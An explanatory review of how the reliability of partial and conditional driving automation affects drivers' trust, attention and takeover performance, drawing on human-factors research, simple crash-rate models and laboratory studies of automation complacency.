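# How the reliability of automated driving changes drivers' trust, attention and response to failures

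## What reliability, trust and automation surprise mean in a car that drives itself part of the time

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches with a person at the wheel. No such system can handle every road and hazard, so the person has to take over when the car meets one it can't handle. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long worried that as failures get rarer, drivers find them harder to catch.

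The argument is that when a system fails less often, its driver becomes more comfortable, trusts it more, and so watches the road less. When a failure does occur, the driver notices it late, responds even later, and fares worse than a warier driver of a less reliable car would have. Carsten and Martens (2018) make most of this argument in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, stating that the more reliable a driver finds the system, the less attention the driver pays and the greater the impact of a failure. They give no data for this claim.

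Each of these links needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be false while the others are true. Drivers who trust the car may still watch the road, out of habit or because the car keeps reminding them to. Drivers who look away may still brake in time if the car gives ten seconds' warning. Even if each failure does more harm, total harm may fall if failures become rare enough. A survey in which owners of reliable cars report high trust does not measure how quickly they brake, and slow braking in a simulator does not prove that reliability caused it.

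### What the driver has to do

The engineering society SAE International publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Two levels matter most here because in both, the machine drives and a human must serve as the backup.

In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. With Ford's BlueCruise, which is already on sale, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Tesla's assisted driving is also Level 2, though it does far more. The version that Tesla announced for China on 4 December 2026 can negotiate intersections and roundabouts and respond to pedestrians, yet Tesla cautions that it "does not make your vehicle autonomous", according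 to Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*. Tesla tells drivers there to keep both hands on the wheel. The level describes the driver's duty, so Level 2 cars can differ widely in what they are able to do.

In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions of road, speed and weather. The driver may look away but must resume steering, braking or both, which is called a takeover, when the car issues a warning called a takeover request. Mercedes-Benz sold such a system, Drive Pilot, in Germany from May 2022, at first for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h and later for speeds up to 95 km/h. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph.

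A buyer in late 2026 will have trouble finding a successor. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the facelifted Mercedes S-Class and EQS came without Drive Pilot and that a new version is in development, with no date given. The facelifted BMW 7 Series also dropped Level 3, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. China approved two Level 3 sedans in December 2025, but only test operators could drive them and the public could not buy them, a Changan manager explained in February in AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), and Ford and General Motors are aiming for 2028. With so few private owners, evidence about everyday use of Level 3 is bound to be limited.

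Level 3 lets drivers look away, but only within limits. Drivers of the Chinese pilot cars may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. Carsten and Martens doubt that the boundary between the levels means much to drivers. They ask how a driver who has stopped watching could know what to do in a takeover. They also expect Level 2 drivers to conclude that a car that steers itself doesn't need their hands on the wheel and, soon after, that it doesn't need their eyes on the road.

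### How often it fails, how much it does, whether it warns

Reliability means how rarely the system meets a situation that it handles wrongly or cannot handle. The figure depends on whether failures are counted per kilometre, per hour or per event. For example, if a car fails to brake for one in five stopped vehicles, and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 20,000 km, it fails on average once every 100,000 km. If those failures occur at random, about 95 in every 100 drivers will cover their first 5,000 km without seeing one, and will have no way to tell from experience that the car misses one stopped vehicle in five.

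Degree of automation is how much of the driving task the system does, which is separate from how reliably it does it. Adaptive cruise control keeps the speed and the gap to the car ahead. Adding lane-keeping raises the degree of automation, but the failure rate may go up or down. Studies that compare automated with manual driving vary the degree of automation, though readers often take the results as findings about reliability. In one simulator experiment that Carsten and Martens recount, drivers with prior experience of hands-off lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control chose, without encouragement, to watch a video for 43% of their motorway time when both were on. The experiment shows what drivers did when relieved of steering and speed control, but not whether they would have kept their eyes on the road if the system had failed twice as often.

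Two cars can be equally reliable by the definition above and still differ in whether they warn the driver. Suppose each reaches the limit of what it can do once every 10,000 km. The first sounds a chime eight seconds before it gives up steering. The second stops steering without any warning, which is called a silent failure. A driver's time budget is the time between a takeover request, or the first visible sign of trouble, and the collision or system limit. The first driver has a time budget of eight seconds, even while reading a message. The second has only the time that remains once the drift becomes visible, and can use it only if already watching the road. A researcher who tested these two cars against each other might well find more crashes in the second, but would be wrong to attribute the difference to reliability.

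The chime has its own reliability, separate from that of the steering. If it sounds before 99 failures in 100, the first car will still fail without warning once in a million kilometres, and its driver will have learned to wait for the chime.

Production cars have differed in this way. Among the models that Carsten and Martens reviewed, some sounded an alert when automated steering cut out at its limits, some changed only a small icon, and some made a sound only if the driver's hands were off the wheel. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a green steering-wheel symbol turned grey, which a driver properly watching the road would notice only by chance. Carsten and Martens add that drivers are likely to assume that a system which is on is working, and that a warning will come if it stops.

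Better chimes solve only part of this, because a car cannot warn of a problem its sensors have not picked up. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has examined nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, in an investigation of how it performs in glare, fog and dust. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency found that the system did not detect the poor visibility and failed to alert drivers until just before impact. An alert that late is of little use to the driver, and it came late because the system had not detected the problem. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes.

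### Trust and the words around it

Trust is the driver's attitude that the system will do what is needed in an uncertain situation where the driver could be hurt if it does not. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, trace the most widely used version of this definition to Lee and See. They separate this attitude from reliance, the behaviour of leaving the driving to the car, because an observer can see only the behaviour.

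Drivers' stated trust in a car can differ greatly from how they act. In a 2016 simulator study by Miller and colleagues, described by Carsten and Martens, many people who had said in a questionnaire that the car could handle a situation intervened when they met it, while others who had said it could not did nothing. A high trust score is therefore weak evidence that a driver has stopped watching.

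Trust calibration is the match between a driver's trust and the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust greater than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is trust below that level. A driver can judge a car's handling of motorway bends correctly but badly misjudge its handling of stopped lorries, so Walker and colleagues want researchers to measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met, as well as by kilometres or hours.

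Their example is a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never dropped much. The study found that limitations drivers did not encounter on the road tend to fade from their understanding of the system. The group was small and the system simple, but the result fits the idea that drivers can lose what they learned from a manual when their drives are uneventful.

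Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee safety. As Carsten and Martens point out, a driver who puts very little trust in a very bad system is perfectly calibrated, and undertrust may help safety by keeping the driver alert. A car that fails once in 100,000 km deserves a good deal of trust, but a driver who trusts it that much may still be looking at a phone when it fails.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than a stated standard requires, and so missing problems or detecting them late. Walker and colleagues use the word to mean overtrust, as many earlier papers do. It is better to keep the attitude and the behaviour separate, because someone who trusts a car far too much may still watch it adequately if the car uses a dashboard camera to enforce this. The definition needs a stated standard because looking less often at something that seldom changes is sensible up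 to a point. To call a driver complacent, we must first say how often the driver should have looked.

Vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one watches for them. Even a driver who understands the car's limits and expects a failure at any moment can miss one after forty minutes of watching.

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the car, understanding its significance and anticipating what will happen next. A driver can watch the road without having it. For example, a driver whose mind has wandered while looking ahead may grab the wheel within a second of an alarm and swerve into a van in the next lane. That takeover would look good if it were judged only by response time.

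### Two kinds of surprise

An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the driver did not expect, or fails to do something the driver expected. The term comes from aviation, where one common definition covers only actions by the automation that the crew neither commanded nor foresaw. In driving, failures to do what the driver expected matter at least as much as unexpected actions.

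A car can surprise its driver with an unexpected action, such as braking hard for nothing, or a missing action, such as failing to slow for a stationary vehicle. Carsten and Martens use similar labels but sort by danger, so they count failing to slow for a traffic light as an unexpected action and treat absent actions as harmless, such as failing to set off when the car ahead does. Sorting by what the car physically does is more useful for judging who will notice. Needless hard braking throws the driver against the belt, so even a driver absorbed in a film will look up. When the car fails to brake, the ride feels the same as before, and the only sign of trouble is outside the windscreen. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that in October 2025 an assisted car in China's Jiangxi province failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in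 its lane and ran into it, killing a family of three.

Engineers can to some extent reduce false alarms by accepting more missed obstacles, or the reverse. If they require stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes, it will brake unnecessarily less often but miss more real obstacles. Because false alarms may be much more common than stopped vehicles, this could reduce the total number of failures, and it would make the ride feel smoother. But the failures that depend on an attentive driver would become more frequent, which a single reliability figure would not show.

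### Bainbridge's ironies

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the rare, hard cases. Automation also takes away the daily practice that kept the operator skilled and the involvement that kept the operator aware of what was going on. When a hard case comes up, an operator who is out of practice has to work out the situation from scratch. In a passage that Carsten and Martens quote, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so an automatic alarm must do the monitoring. She also found it ironic to install a machine because it outperforms the operator and then ask the operator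 to check that it is performing well.

Walker and colleagues cite her to support the view that human-factors problems grow as a system becomes more reliable. But the phrase they quote is about control systems that are "more advanced", and an advanced system may do more of the task, fail less often, or both. Her operators also differ from motorists, who often have only seconds to act but may still drive by hand on many trips and so keep some of their skill. Her argument makes the chain from reliability to late response plausible. To test it for cars, an experimenter has to vary only how often the car fails, while keeping what it does and whether it warns the driver the same.

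## Theory: why attention falls and when the whole still becomes safer

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people who only watch a machine are poorly prepared to step in when it fails. Whether they respond less well as the machine becomes more reliable depends on why their attention falls, which researchers have not settled. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers understand well the circumstances in which people monitor automation poorly, but have lacked strong psychological theory.

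There are three common explanations for why attention falls during automated driving. Drivers may learn to expect that nothing will go wrong, judge that looking isn't worth the effort, or be unable to keep watching however hard they try. All three can be true of the same driver, but they lead to different predictions about whether a more reliable car makes its driver less attentive and whether telling the driver to pay attention helps.

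### Learned expectation

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, to driving. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts what a person is about to see, hear and feel. People then respond to the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and what they sense.

A driver following another car at a steady distance expects the image of that car to stay the same size. If the car ahead brakes, its image grows, an effect called looming. The driver can remove the error between the expected and actual image by accepting that the gap is closing, by braking, or both.

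If the driver already expects the image to grow, there is no prediction error and so no reason to brake. Engström and colleagues describe a real near-crash in which a driver approached a truck that was turning off the road and did not slow down, presumably because trucks that start to turn off nearly always finish the turn. Another vehicle blocked this truck, and it stopped halfway. In three of thirty heavy-vehicle crashes from an earlier analysis, drivers kept up their speed on a motorway on-ramp with a stopped vehicle ahead, apparently because they expected to merge before they reached it.

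A driver who regularly uses adaptive cruise control learns what it looks like when the car closes on slower traffic and then slows by itself. If one day the car does not slow, the approach looks normal until the moment when the car should have begun to brake. The account therefore predicts that even a driver who is watching the road will brake late.

The account also explains why drivers look away. Each prediction has a degree of certainty, called its precision. Engström and colleagues propose treating trust in automation as the precision of the driver's predictions about what the car will do. People look at the road to reduce uncertainty, so a driver who is already nearly certain that the car will stay safely in its lane gains little by looking.

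That certainty may be misplaced. If automatic steering works badly on snowy roads, and the driver seldom drives on snow, the driver may be much too sure that the car can handle it. Justified certainty can also leave a driver exposed, because someone who correctly believes that the car almost never fails will still be unprepared when it does. Engström and colleagues class such cases as more or less bad luck, since nobody who learns from regularities can prepare for every rare event.

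Uncertainty can make people safer. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, crashes fell significantly, though many people had expected them to rise. The number of crashes took two years to return to its old level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers no longer trusted their own predictions and so took more care until the new side became familiar. Sweden also lowered speed limits around the time of the switch, so caution may not explain the whole drop.

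In conditional automation (Level 3), where the driver is allowed to stop watching, the same reasoning could explain why drivers are slow to take over. Engström and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers take five to seven seconds to resume control. They suggest that a driver who has stopped predicting the traffic must rebuild those predictions before being able to notice that something is wrong.

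If expectations come from experience, a warning in the manual should do little to change those formed over months of uneventful driving. This fits the adaptive cruise control study, in which drivers tended to forget limitations they had never met. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers misjudge a system's limits because they have seldom seen it approach them. They recommend that the car give clear feedback on the state of the automation so that drivers can learn from it. A general reminder to watch the road would not provide that experience or feedback.

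The paper offers a way of interpreting behaviour but does not test it with an experiment. Most people could explain the near-crash with the truck without neuroscience, by saying that the driver assumed the truck would get out of the way. Engström and colleagues concede that when a car ahead brakes without warning, their theory adds nothing to existing explanations of when the driver brakes. The theory also gives no figure for how much less a driver looks when failures become half as common.

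### Rational sampling

Drivers looked away from the road before cars could steer themselves. In *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*, Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967) assumed that a driver looks at the road only some of the time. Between looks, the driver grows less certain of the car's position and of whether an obstacle has appeared. When this uncertainty passes a threshold, the driver looks again.

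They tested the idea on an interstate highway and a racetrack, using a visor that repeatedly blocked the driver's view. They set the speed in some runs and the length of the blackouts in others. The faster the car went, the shorter the blackouts had to be. An experienced driver could keep control with half a second of sight between blackouts.

Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues (2016), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited*, calculated from these data that one participant could drive about 30 metres blind at any of the speeds tested. At 60 km/h that takes 1.8 seconds, and at 120 km/h it takes 0.9 seconds. They turned the idea into a formula:

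distance driven without looking = U / D

Here D is the number of events per metre the driver needs to take in, such as a bend or an approaching car, and U is the most uncertainty the driver will tolerate. If D doubles, the driver goes half as far between looks.

Kujala and colleagues then had 97 people drive in a simulator, where they chose both their speed and when to look at the road. The distance they drove without looking varied with the demands of the road much as expected, while the time between looks varied less. Some people consistently drove further without looking than others. Experienced drivers kept their lane more accurately over similar distances without looking, but experience had unexpectedly little effect on the distance people chose.

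These participants were all driving by hand. To apply the formula to automation, we can count only the events that need the driver. If the car improves so that it needs help once every ten kilometres instead of once every kilometre, the driver should go ten times as far between looks. Taken literally, this means the driver of a very good car would look up only every few kilometres, which would not be sensible. The formula leaves out how much harm each event could do, which other models of attention include. In one that Engström and colleagues describe, called SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy, value), people look most where something is likely to happen and where knowing about it matters. A driver who believes that a missed lorry could be fatal then has reason to keep looking even if the car almost never misses one.

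On this account, looking less often at a more reliable system can be sensible. The psychologist Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise machines, argued that it is wrong to call operators complacent merely because they missed a signal. To show complacency, an investigator must work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and show that the operator looked less often. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

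Even an ideal monitor misses some failures because they happen between looks. A driver might look at the road for two seconds in every ten and need to notice a failure within three seconds to avoid a crash. If failures start at random moments, this driver will miss half of them through timing alone. Whether two seconds in ten is too little depends on how common failures are, how bad they are and what else the driver could be doing.

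*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. In the model, the best strategy was to look equally often however reliable the automation was. People who worked with constant, highly reliable automation fell further short of this ideal, but they became more efficient with time, which does not fit the idea that they were growing complacent. The result shows that looking less where less happens is not always the best strategy, because the best strategy depends on the costs that the modeller assigns to looking and to missing something.

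The best support for this account comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, which finds complacency when people have manual tasks that compete with the automated one for their attention. If people simply could not sustain attention, they should fail even with nothing else to do. In a car, the competing task is often using a phone.

If drivers weigh the advantages and drawbacks of paying attention, instructions should help when they change what a driver believes about either. "This car may not brake for a stopped lorry" gives the driver a reason to look for one, whereas "stay alert" adds no information. A reminder should work if there is a penalty for looking away, for example if the car switches off the assistance when the driver ignores the reminder. Accurate information can also reduce attention, because a nervous driver who learns that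 the car fails less often than feared has good reason to watch the road less.

### Vigilance decrement and mind wandering

Both accounts so far assume that drivers could keep watching if they expected trouble or thought it worthwhile. The vigilance decrement casts doubt on this, because it affects even people who know that watching is their job.

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes two explanations for why attention falls. According to underload theory, monotonous watching bores people, who then turn to other activities or thoughts for stimulation. According to overload theory, sustained attention is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. Chong and Baldwin doubt that this resource is literally fuel, because the brain uses about as much energy at rest as it does during a task. They think the two theories may describe different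 kinds of fatigue, one caused by monotony and the other by effort.

They also describe a simulator study by Körber and colleagues in which people monitored an automated car. Over the session, the participants' pupils shrank, a sign of lower arousal, and their reactions to unusual sounds tended to slow. The participants also reported more mind wandering at the end. This is evidence that monitoring an automated car tires people, but it does not show that a more reliable car tires them more.

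*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on mind wandering, or thoughts unrelated to the task at hand. People spend between 24% and 60% of their time on such thoughts, depending on the study. Their minds wander more when a task is monotonous, familiar, easy or long, and watching a capable car on a familiar motorway can be all four. In one flight-simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system, and they thought about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. The experimenters varied how much the automation did, so the result is only limited evidence about the effects of reliability.

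Mind wandering is hard to spot because the driver's eyes may stay on the road. Gouraud and colleagues describe evidence that people take in less of their surroundings while their minds wander, and understand less of what they do take in. They suggest that relying on automation frees up attention, which then drifts to other thoughts. They add that mind wandering may instead make people more inclined to rely on automation, and that the data cannot yet show which comes first.

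On this account, the effect of greater reliability on attention depends on how often the car already fails. In a laboratory task, going from a signal every minute to one every half hour makes watching much duller. But on a 100 km trip, a car that fails once in 1,000 km has about a 90% chance of not failing, and one that fails once in 100,000 km has about a 99.9% chance. Most trips in either car are uneventful, so boredom and fatigue should be about equally severe. If these were the only reasons for poor attention, most of the harm would come from asking a person to watch at all, and making an already reliable car more reliable would add little to it.

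The result is different for the same two cars if drivers learn from experience what to expect. Over 20,000 km, the first driver will see about twenty failures and the second will probably see none. The two drivers should come to expect failures at very different rates, even though any single trip feels the same in both cars.

An experimenter could separate these effects by testing drivers again after a night's sleep, which should restore a driver who is tired from watching but not erase an expectation built up over months. Taking away the phone should help a driver who has been choosing entertainment over watching the road, but a bored driver may only daydream more.

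Instructions should do little for a driver who is already trying to watch and failing. A well-timed prompt could do more, by interrupting a stray thought or breaking the monotony, though the benefit may not last. Rewards also seem to help. Chong and Baldwin cite an experiment in which people paid attention better and for longer when they were rewarded for good performance. This suggests that people have some control over the decline, and that it happens partly because paying attention takes more effort as a long watch goes on.

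### Fewer failures against more misses

Suppose attention does fall as reliability rises. Whether crashes rise too depends on two numbers. Let F be the number of failures per million kilometres that need the driver, and let m be the miss probability, the share of those failures that the driver does not catch in time. If every missed failure ends in a crash, the number of crashes per million kilometres is

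C = F × m

Suppose a car has 10,000 such failures per million kilometres, or one every 100 km, and its driver misses 1% of them, which causes 100 crashes. An update then halves the failures to 5,000, but the driver relaxes and misses 3%. Crashes rise to 150, even though the car is more reliable.

Now suppose the update instead cuts failures to 100, and the driver relaxes so much as to miss 30%. Crashes fall to 30. This driver is thirty times as likely to miss any given failure, but there are a hundred times fewer failures to miss. (These figures are invented. Estimating m for real drivers takes experiments in which a reliable system fails.)

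Crashes rise only if the miss probability m grows by a larger factor than failures fall. Because m cannot exceed 1, crashes C cannot exceed failures F, which limits the harm inattention can do. In the example, the original car crashed 100 times per million kilometres. If the new car fails fewer than 100 times over that distance, it must crash less often than the original, even if its driver is asleep.

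The improvement needed for this guarantee depends on how careful the driver was before. To be certain of a gain, a driver who used to miss 1% of failures needs a car more than a hundred times as reliable, while one who used to miss half of them needs a car only a little more than twice as reliable. A modest improvement could therefore increase risk the most for attentive drivers.

### A toy model of a driver who chooses how much to watch

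The examples above assume values for m. A small model can show what happens if drivers choose how much attention to pay by weighing effort against danger, as rational sampling supposes. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let a be the driver's attention, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Over a million kilometres, full attention has a felt cost k in effort and boredom, so attention a costs ka. Each crash has a felt cost L. The driver misses fewer failures by paying more attention, according to m = e^(−βa), where β measures how much attention helps. The driver chooses a to minimise the total felt cost:

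ka + FLm

Extra attention costs k per unit and saves βFLm per unit in expected crashes. The driver keeps adding attention until these are equal, so that βFLm = k. Dividing both sides by βL gives

C = F × m = k / (βL)

F has dropped out of the right-hand side. As long as a lies between its limits of 0 and 1, the number of crashes does not depend on how reliable the car is. With β = 5 and k/L = 50, the model gives these results:

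| Failures needing the driver per million km (F) | Attention (a) | Miss probability (m) | Crashes per million km (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.7% | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

When F is above about 1,480, the driver is already fully attentive, and each improvement to the car reduces crashes. As F falls from about 1,480 to 10, the driver relaxes just enough to keep crashes constant. The car becomes a hundred times as reliable between the second row and the fourth, but the only benefit is the driver's comfort. Below F = 10, the driver is completely inattentive and cannot relax further, so C equals F and crashes fall again.

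A k/L of 50 means that this driver minds the effort of watching for a million kilometres as much as 50 crashes. That value is far too high for anyone who takes crashes seriously and serves only to keep the arithmetic simple. If k/L were 0.5, the flat stretch would lie at 0.1 crashes and run from about 15 failures per million kilometres down to 0.1.

The exact cancellation depends on each extra bit of attention cutting the miss probability by the same proportion. If instead m = 1 − a, so that each bit of attention prevents the same number of misses, the driver would watch fully while F was above 50 and not at all once it fell below. Crashes would then jump from zero to nearly 50 as the car improved. With m = 1/(1 + βa), where the first bit of attention helps most and the rest helps much less, C would fall as F fell, but more slowly. Cutting failures from 250 to 40 would reduce crashes from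 50 to 20. As the car improves, a driver who makes sensible trade-offs can therefore have more crashes, fewer or the same number, depending on how misses fall with attention, which nobody has measured well.

The model also assumes that the driver knows F. On the flat stretch, a driver who thinks failures are half as common as they are will crash twice as often as the table shows. Drivers who have never seen a failure could be wrong by much more. But a driver who keeps watching the road from habit gets the full benefit of a better car. If that driver still misses 1% of failures when F falls from 1,000 to 100, crashes fall from 10 to 1.

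The other quantities may also change. If watching becomes more tiring over a long drive, k rises, and so do crashes. If rare failures leave drivers surprised and out of practice, attention does less good, so β falls and crashes also rise. Earlier and clearer warnings should raise β, which can make drivers safer even if they watch less. Doubling β to 10 would halve the crashes on the flat stretch to 5, while attention at F = 1,000 would fall from 0.92 to 0.53.

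### How lateness becomes severity

In the theory so far, a driver either catches a failure or misses it. But many drivers respond late, and how late they are affects how hard the car hits. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 48 metres to stop. If the automation fails to brake for an obstacle and the driver brakes 50 metres away from it, the car stops with about two metres to spare.

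Braking half a second later turns a safe stop into a serious crash, in which the car hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h. After a one-second delay, the car has travelled another 28 metres, has only 22 metres left to brake, and hits the obstacle at about 73 km/h.

This happens because a braking car loses less speed per metre at first than at the end. It loses only 27 km/h in the first 22 metres and the other 73 km/h in the last 26 metres, which the late driver no longer has. To estimate the harm, we need to multiply the number of crashes by their average severity. If reliability makes drivers slower to respond, it can increase both the share of failures that end in a crash and the harm per crash.

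### The comparison with manual driving

A buyer deciding whether to use such a system needs to know whether it crashes less often than a person driving by hand, which is a separate question from whether it is safer than the previous version. In the second invented example, the better car cut crashes from 100 to 30 per million kilometres. If people driving by hand on the same roads crash twice per million kilometres, the improved car still crashes fifteen times as often as they do. Conversely, a new version that crashes more often than its predecessor is still safer than driving by hand if it crashes less often than people do.

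Suppose crashes are equally severe in both cases, and the manual rate is again two per million kilometres. A car with 100 failures per million kilometres is then safer than manual driving only if its driver misses fewer than 2% of them. With 10 failures, the driver can miss nearly 20%. With one failure, the car is safer even if the driver never watches. The car is dangerous when failures are too rare to keep a driver watching but too common for it to be safe without one. In the toy model, the car remains five times as dangerous as manual driving throughout the flat stretch, and becomes safer only when F drops below 2.

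A fair comparison also has to use the same kinds of road and similar cars. People tend to use automation on motorways, where manual driving is safer per kilometre than in towns, so comparing those kilometres with an average for all roads would make the system look safer than it is. The manual driver's car should be the same age and have the same automatic emergency braking, since someone who turns off automated steering usually keeps the emergency braking on.

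## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable machines

Researchers can measure what share of failures people miss only by letting a machine fail while someone is watching it. That is dangerous in a moving car, so much of the early evidence comes from experiments with simulated aircraft instruments on a computer screen. The best-known result is more about how steady a machine's reliability is than how high it is, although later writers cite these experiments to show that reliable machines make people inattentive.

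### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs on one monitor. The adults used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third job was to watch four gauges, which software mostly did for them.

Each gauge had a pointer that normally wobbled around the centre of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the centre, which counted as a malfunction. If the software detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press the right key. After ten seconds the malfunction cleared by itself. In the terms used for cars, the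 missed malfunctions were silent failures with a time budget of ten seconds.

The participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The researchers then told them to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks because software would monitor the gauges, but warned them that it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch anything it missed.

For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%) for some of them and 9 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was about 72% in both groups, which left people an average of 4.5 failures per block to catch, so the groups differed only in whether reliability changed.

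In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught. In each of the eleven remaining blocks, the group whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without help, so a difference in skill does not explain the gap.

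For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. People in the constant group caught more malfunctions than before but still fewer than the other group, so the kind of automation people had used affected how well they watched even after it was gone.

The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people often form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop re-examining that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. People have less chance to form a fixed view of software that changes every ten minutes. This explanation is close to the learned-expectation account of attention, but it includes the idea that people may need to see the machine's performance vary to keep checking it.

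Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in scores on the other two jobs, the joystick and the fuel. People in the constant group should have done better at these jobs if they had moved their attention there from the gauges. The lost attention doesn't seem to have helped their other work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people neglect a machine because they have better things to do. However, the scores may have been too coarse to show a small gain. In a companion experiment with the same jobs, fuel scores varied enormously from person to person.

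Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people on this flight simulation. When people had other tasks besides watching the gauges, they were substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes under automation if its reliability was constant than if it changed. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability changed, when they had only the gauges to watch.

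### Higher reliability and missed failures

In the 1992 data, people whose software always caught 87.5% of malfunctions did not differ significantly from people whose software always caught 56.25%, a result Parasuraman and colleagues called somewhat surprising. Much of the later literature nevertheless treats the 1993 result as evidence about the level of reliability. For example, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes it as showing the most complacency when reliability was both high and constant.

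If the researchers divided the 24 participants evenly, each of the two levels compared had only six people, so only a very large difference would have reached significance. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that higher reliability causes more misses, but it cannot rule it out.

Even if higher reliability raised the share of failures that people missed, it probably reduced the number they missed. People with the more reliable software could miss at most two failures per block. People with the less reliable software had seven, and they probably did not catch nearly all of them, given the constant group's low detection rate.

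Other experiments did find that the level of reliability matters. Merritt and colleagues describe one in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand, so even unreliable automation reduced their attention. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on a similar flight simulation with three kinds of reliability, and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant.

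*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested systems closer in reliability to real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and realistic levels of reliability impaired their monitoring severely. Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and when the display was more demanding to check.

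These results support the chain from reliability to trust to poor monitoring better than the 1992 data do, because reliability itself varied and trust changed with it. The evidence that trust worsens monitoring is weaker. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse overall. Trust may have made them careless, but poor monitoring could just as easily have produced their high trust, because someone who misses a failure may never learn that it happened and so has no reason to lose trust. In the gauge experiments, a missed fault disappeared after ten seconds without any consequence.

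People's attitudes to monitoring may affect how often they check automated systems, separately from their trust in them. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems when they were busy. Participants' attitudes to monitoring helped predict their answers even after the researchers allowed for their general tendency to trust machines. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what the same people would do at a real control panel.

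### One failure, and too many

Most of the machines in these experiments failed far more often than any car on sale. Even the more reliable software in the 1992 experiment failed twice every ten minutes. A car that failed as often at 100 km/h would need its driver to intervene about every eight kilometres. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency might limit performance even at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but did not test this.

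Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the software fail only once in a session. People who were also doing other tasks were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session than early. Bailey and Scerbo likewise tested whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions. A single failure is much closer to what drivers face than repeated failures are, since most drives contain none.

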